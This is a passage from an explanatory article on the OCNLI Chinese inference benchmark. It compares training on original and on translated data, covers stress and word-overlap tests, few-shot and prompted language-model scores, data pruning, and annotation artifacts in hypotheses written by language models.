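| OCNLI, larger sample | 10,000 | 73.6% | – |
| OCNLI, without premises shared with the evaluation data | 30,000 | 76.4% | – |
| OCNLI, full | 50,000 | 78.2% | 61.3% |
| XNLI, machine-translated | 392,000 | 70.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 443,000 | 75.6% | 63.7% |

On the OCNLI test, training on 3,000 original pairs gave almost as high a score as training on 392,000 translated pairs from XNLI. Adding the XNLI data to the full OCNLI training set lowered the score by 2.6 points. CMNLI, the other translation of MNLI, gave results similar to XNLI's.

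Hu and colleagues cautioned that the comparison is not entirely fair, because OCNLI's training and test pairs come from the same texts and the same writers. A model trained on OCNLI can learn those writers' habits, and the hypothesis-only test shows how much they can help. RoBERTa scored 65.0% on OCNLI when given only the hypotheses, just 5 points less than the XNLI-trained model scored when given the premises too. Premises shared between the training and test sets are a smaller concern, since training on the 30,000-pair set, which shares none with the test set, still gave a score 6 points higher than training on XNLI.

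Besides translation, the two training sets differ in subject matter, and their labellers may have applied different standards. Artetxe and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of translation by collecting 2,490 test pairs written originally in Spanish. A multilingual model scored 81.0% on them after training on MNLI in English and 81.3% after training on a machine translation of MNLI into Spanish, so machine translation did no measurable harm. The result may not hold for Chinese, which is much less similar to English, but it suggests that translation alone is a doubtful explanation for an 8-point gap.

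The diagnostic set is a better basis for comparison because its writers did not write either training set. OCNLI's advantage disappears on it. The three scores are within 2.4 points of each other, and the XNLI-trained model's score varied by more than that between training runs. However, Hu and colleagues report that about 25,000 OCNLI pairs were enough to match the full XNLI set, which is some 16 times larger. The 2020 results therefore support the claim that original pairs are more efficient training data, but not the claim that they produce a better model of Chinese inference in general.

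None of the models did well on the diagnostic set. Xu and colleagues report that an OCNLI-trained RoBERTa scored 74% on questions about the time of events but only 43% on monotonicity, which concerns whether a sentence stays true when a word in it is replaced with a more general or more specific one. All three models they tested also wrongly concluded that Ma Li is Li Qin's mother from the sentence "Ma Li and her mother Li Qin live here together".

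In another pair, the premise is that Xiaohong is sad (难过) and the hypothesis is that she is ugly (难看). The two Chinese sentences differ by one character, and BERT and a third model, XLNet, labeled the pair as entailment. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models tended to predict entailment when sentences shared characters, and further tests confirmed this bias in 2021.

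## How OCNLI was used from 2021 to 2026

By 2021, English had more than a million labelled inference pairs, and researchers could train a multilingual model on English data and test it directly in Chinese. If that worked well enough, they would have little reason to pay students to write Chinese hypotheses.

### Original Chinese and a million English pairs

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* with XLM-R, a model pretrained on unlabelled text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on English pairs alone, Chinese pairs alone, or a mixture. They called the English-only setting "zero-shot" because the model saw no Chinese inference examples before the test. The full English set had about 1.3 million pairs from SNLI, MNLI and two other datasets. They also trained a Chinese RoBERTa for comparison, and averaged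 five training runs for each score.

Besides OCNLI's development set, they used four groups of tests that they had built or expanded. Chinese HANS contains pairs with misleading word overlap. The stress tests are mostly existing pairs with a small change, such as a synonym or an irrelevant clause. The diagnostic set extends CLUE's 514 linguist-written pairs to 2,122. The logic set contains puzzles generated from templates.

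| Model and training data | OCNLI development set | Chinese HANS | Stress tests | Diagnostic set | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 50,000 XNLI pairs | 67.4% | 49.5% | 59.4% | 62.9% | 46.6% |
| RoBERTa, all of XNLI | 70.3% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa, OCNLI | 79.1% | 71.7% | 64.5% | 67.8% | 47.5% |
| XLM-R, all of XNLI | 72.6% | 57.7% | 66.9% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| XLM-R, OCNLI | 79.2% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 54.3% |
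| XLM-R, MNLI in English | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 70.2% | 49.1% |
| XLM-R, all English data | 73.7% | 69.6% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 55.4% |
| XLM-R, all English data and XNLI | 74.1% | 66.9% | 73.6% | 71.4% | 57.7% |
| XLM-R, all English data and OCNLI | 82.2% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 58.0% |

Training on 1.3 million English pairs gave lower scores on OCNLI's development set than training on 50,000 Chinese pairs, and training on both gave the highest scores. All the scores in this column are probably slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues chose their training settings using the same development set.

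The last row is the best evidence that original Chinese data is useful. Adding OCNLI to the English data improved every score, even on tests where knowing the habits of OCNLI's writers should help much less. Adding XNLI instead lowered three of the five scores. One likely reason is that XNLI's training pairs are translated from MNLI, so the model had already trained on the same content in English.

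OCNLI did less well on its own. On the diagnostic set, RoBERTa scored about the same when trained on OCNLI as on all of XNLI, and 5 points higher than when trained on an XNLI sample of OCNLI's size. This matches the 2020 finding that original pairs are more efficient but that a much larger translated set can match them. XLM-R trained only on English data scored higher than RoBERTa trained on either dataset.

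The study also comes closer than the 2020 experiments to isolating the effect of translation, because XLM-R was trained on the same pairs in English and in machine-translated Chinese. The two versions scored within a point of each other on OCNLI, but the one trained on Chinese scored about 9 points lower on Chinese HANS and the diagnostic set, even though those tests are also in Chinese. Artetxe and colleagues had found no such harm in Spanish, so the effect may depend on the language or on what the test measures.

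English-only training worked even for some features peculiar to Chinese. Hu and colleagues wrote pairs around four-character idioms such as 打草惊蛇, literally "hit the grass and startle the snake", which means to act carelessly and alert an enemy. XLM-R trained on English scored 74.3% on these pairs, while the best Chinese RoBERTa scored 68.0%. XLM-R had presumably learned the idioms from Chinese text during pretraining, so it only had to learn the task from the English pairs. Adding OCNLI to the English data helped more with the timing of events, raising accuracy from 75.7% to 84.5%.

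### The word-overlap shortcut

Chinese HANS tests Xu and colleagues' suspicion that models predict entailment just because two sentences share words. It follows an English test set from 2019 that tests for the same weakness. In one pair, the premise is "We left the bank clerk in the cinema" and the hypothesis is "The bank clerk left us in the cinema". In another, the premise "Who told you that all lawyers wear suits" contains the whole hypothesis, "All lawyers wear suits", but implies that it is false.

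Models could have learned from OCNLI to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses only words from the premise. Hu and colleagues found that 79.5% of such pairs in the dataset were entailments. They then wrote 40 templates based on the sentence structures of these pairs and used them to generate 1,941 new pairs.

RoBERTa trained on OCNLI got 99.7% of the entailments right but only 60.9% of the other pairs. Five Chinese speakers who voted on a sample got 98% right overall. The model had therefore learned to treat overlap between the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment, despite the rule against hypotheses with more than 70% overlap.

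The rule may still have reduced the problem. RoBERTa trained on XNLI, which had no such rule, classified 45.8% of the non-entailments correctly. With XLM-R, the advantage of training on OCNLI over XNLI was smaller, 47.1% against 41.4%, and training on English MNLI gave 53.9%. The templates came from OCNLI, which could favour models trained on it.

Results on the synonym and antonym tests were less favorable. Hu and colleagues built the synonym test by replacing a word with a synonym, so the correct answer was always entailment, and the antonym test by using an antonym to create a contradiction.

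| Model and training data | Synonyms | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, XNLI | 99.8% | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa, OCNLI | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 100.0% | 55.5% |
| XLM-R, OCNLI | 88.6% | 71.3% |
| XLM-R, all English data | 97.6% | 80.4% |
| XLM-R, all English data and OCNLI | 95.1% | 81.9% |

Hu and colleagues took the antonym scores as a sign that models need either expert-written Chinese data or a huge English dataset to learn antonyms. But a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences look nearly identical can get a perfect score on synonyms and will do badly on antonyms. XNLI-trained models fit this description. Training on OCNLI made models less inclined to answer "entailment", which raised their antonym scores and lowered their synonym scores. Averaged over both tests, RoBERTa scored 3 points lower with OCNLI than with XNLI, while XLM-R scored 2 points higher. XLM-R did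 well on both tests when trained on all the English data, and adding OCNLI made little difference.

Another stress test appended an irrelevant true statement, such as "true is not false", to one of the sentences. Scores fell much more when it was added to the hypothesis than when it was added to the premise. RoBERTa trained on OCNLI scored 53.0% in the first case and 73.4% in the second. Including a negation in the statement lowered scores by only about one more point, so the models evidently depended on much more of the hypothesis's wording than words like "not".

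### Learning from 32 examples

*FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used OCNLI to test how well models learn from very little data. The models got 32 labelled pairs for training and another 32 for choosing settings.

| Method, using RoBERTa | Accuracy on OCNLI |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 38.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0% |
| No training examples, fill-in-the-blank prompt | 40.3% |
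| PET | 44.0% |
| EFL | 66.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than guessing. PET (Pattern Exploiting Training) turns each example into a sentence with a blank, so the model can use what it learned in pretraining about which words fit where. Even so, PET scored less than 4 points higher than a similar prompt with no training examples.

EFL (Entailment as Few-shot Learner) seems to do far better on OCNLI, but it had the advantage of earlier training on the same task. The method recasts every task as inference, so it first trains a model on a large inference dataset. Xu and colleagues used CMNLI, which has about 390,000 machine-translated pairs. Most FewCLUE tasks are not inference tasks, so EFL did not have this advantage on them.

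EFL's 66.2% is therefore weak evidence of how much a model can learn from 32 examples. In 2020, RoBERTa had scored about 70% on OCNLI after training on translated pairs alone, so the 32 original pairs may have added nothing. The preparation also worked less well with ERNIE 1.0, another Chinese model, which scored only 48.7% with EFL.

These results also qualify the case against translated data. A researcher with only 32 original pairs would have done much better to start from translated data, though the 2020 results suggest that 3,000 original pairs would have been almost as good as the translated data.

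### The CLUE leaderboard

After OCNLI replaced CMNLI in 2020, it contributed to the average score by which CLUE ranked models.

In 2022, two models passed the human average for the first time, according to *Tencent and Alibaba's AI models understand Chinese better than humans* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tencent's Hunyuan scored 86.918 and Alibaba's AliceMind scored 86.685, compared with 86.678 for humans.

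The article gives only average scores, so it doesn't show whether either model matched people on OCNLI. Human scores on individual CLUE tasks range from 66% for sorting app descriptions to 98% for working out what a pronoun refers to, and the human score on OCNLI is 90.3%. A model could score several points below people on OCNLI and still match their average by scoring higher on app descriptions.

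A summary page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a highest OCNLI test score of 87.8% without naming the model. If the figure is right, the gap between the best model and the undergraduate panel had shrunk from 12 points to 2.5, which is within the sampling error of the human score. The model would also have scored slightly above the 87% that individual annotators reached in the 2020 relabelling.

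### Language models without fine-tuning

Large language models can attempt OCNLI from a written instruction, with or without a few examples, whereas developers fine-tuned earlier models on its 50,000 training pairs. An OCNLI score therefore no longer always shows how well a model learned from those pairs. *GLM-130B* (2022) introduced a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters and tested it from instructions on CLUE development sets. The model scored 74.7% on OCNLI with no examples. It beat ERNIE Titan 3.0, a model twice its size, on all 12 Chinese tasks tested.

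The more recent scores below come from Wizwand's *Chinese Reasoning on OCNLI*, which lists results from April 2026 for nine models given five examples each.

| Model | OCNLI or other inference pairs supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2020) | 50,000, fine-tuned | 78.2% |
| XLM-R (2021) | 50,000 and 1.3 million English pairs, fine-tuned | 82.2% |
| GLM-130B (2022) | none | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 5, in the prompt | 74.4% |
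| Llama-3.3-70B (2026) | 5, in the prompt | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (2026) | 5, in the prompt | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2026) | 5, in the prompt | 43.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (2026) | 5, in the prompt | 18.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B's 74% may involve more actual inference than the 2020 RoBERTa's 78%, so RoBERTa's higher score doesn't mean it understood Chinese better. Fine-tuning taught RoBERTa where OCNLI's annotators drew the line between "must be true" and "probably true". It also taught RoBERTa which words went with which label, and those associations were enough to score 65% without the premise. Qwen was prompted with only five examples, so it had to guess the annotators' standard and had far less opportunity to learn these associations.

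Prompted scores also depend on whether the model answers in the expected form. Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model, scored well below the 33% that guessing would give. Poor Chinese alone would not produce such a low score, so the testers' software probably failed to recognize many of the model's answers.

Another risk is that a model saw the questions during training. OCNLI's training and development pairs have been online with their labels since 2020, and developers train language models on large amounts of web text. The test labels are not public, but researchers who prompt language models often test them on the development set, as GLM-130B's developers did. Scores around 70% give little sign that these models had memorized the answers. A score above 95% would be more suspicious, given how often OCNLI's annotators disagreed.

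No leading model of 2026 appears to have a published OCNLI score. The models on Wizwand's list are smaller or older, so 74.4% may not be the highest score that prompting can achieve.

### Which pairs models learn from

Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, used OCNLI for a different purpose: to find out whether training could skip the easy examples. They measured how easy a pair was by its pointwise V-information (PVI), which compares two fine-tuned models, one that sees the sentences and one that sees nothing:

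PVI = log₂ [ p(correct label, given the sentences) / p(correct label, given nothing) ]

If the model without the sentences gives the correct label a probability of one third, and the model with them gives it 0.9, the PVI is log₂ 2.7, or about 1.4 bits. A negative value means that the model with the sentences gives the correct label a lower probability than the model without them.

Chen and Zhou removed the pairs with the highest PVI and trained a Chinese BERT on the rest.

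| Easiest pairs removed | OCNLI | CMNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 79.2% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 49.4% | 62.0% |
| 90% | 23.0% | 17.3% |

Removing 30% of OCNLI lowered accuracy by 7 points, although Chen and Zhou write in their abstract that removing 10% to 30% of the data lowers it by at most 0.76 points. That limit holds for OCNLI only at 10%, and they recommend removing no more than about a tenth of the dataset.

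Chen and Zhou suggest that the loss occurs because models learn basic patterns from the easy pairs, including the link between negation and contradiction. Some of those patterns are artifacts, but they also help on test pairs that share them. OCNLI's smaller size doesn't explain the loss. In the 2020 experiments, tripling the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs added only 2.8 points, so removing a random 30% should lower the score by about one point.

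Wrong labels are probably another cause. Mislabelled pairs are hard for a model that has learned the task properly, so removing easy pairs raises the share of wrong labels. Chen and Zhou trained on 40,340 pairs, nearly all with only the writer's label. If about 9% of those labels were wrong, as the 2020 relabelling suggests, about 3,600 pairs would be mislabelled, almost as many as the 4,000 left after removing 90%. This would help explain why the model trained on the hardest tenth did worse than guessing.

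Chen and Zhou's scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard. Their training and test sets add up to 50,437 pairs, exactly the size of OCNLI's official training set, so they evidently split that set in two. Most of their test labels had therefore never been put to a vote either.

### Artifacts in hypotheses written by language models

OCNLI's makers had tried to reduce artifacts by changing what they asked students to write. By 2025, dataset makers could have a language model write the hypotheses instead. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether this reduced artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received, then trained a BERT model on the hypotheses alone.

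It labelled between 86% and 96% of the machine-written hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of those in SNLI. The machine-written hypotheses were repetitive. In the training set of about 134,000 pairs with hypotheses by GPT-4, "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times, usually as a contradiction of what the people in the premise were doing. A dataset written by one language model lacks the variety that OCNLI got from its 145 writers.

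The models' hypotheses also shared some patterns with those written by people. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. These experiments were in English and used models that are now old, but in a pilot study for *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) found that common words in hypotheses written by GPT-5.2 were still associated with particular labels.

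SEA-NLI has 2,160 pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, each in English and a local language. Like OCNLI, it was created in response to translated datasets, but it focuses more on cultural knowledge. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The pair is a contradiction because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

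Chomphooyod and colleagues went further than OCNLI's limit on negators. They told GPT-5.2 not to make contradictions by simple negation, banned words such as "only" and "always" from neutral and contradictory hypotheses, and limited differences in length. They also had GPT-5.2 rewrite pairs that simpler models could label correctly, and native speakers checked the results.

To test for remaining artifacts, Chomphooyod and colleagues gave two versions of Google's Gemma model the hypotheses without the premises. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the dataset was robust against simple artifacts.

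This test is much weaker than the one that exposed OCNLI's artifacts, in which RoBERTa was trained on 50,000 labelled OCNLI hypotheses. The Gemma models appear to have been prompted rather than trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses. A prompted model cannot learn which words go with which label in a particular dataset, so it can score poorly even if the hypotheses are full of clues.

Another check by Chomphooyod and colleagues did find that the length of the hypothesis gave a clue to the label in the harder part of SEA-NLI. A rule that used only length, labelling the longest hypotheses as entailments and the shortest as neutral, reached an F1 score of 54%. They attribute this to the large share of entailments in that part.
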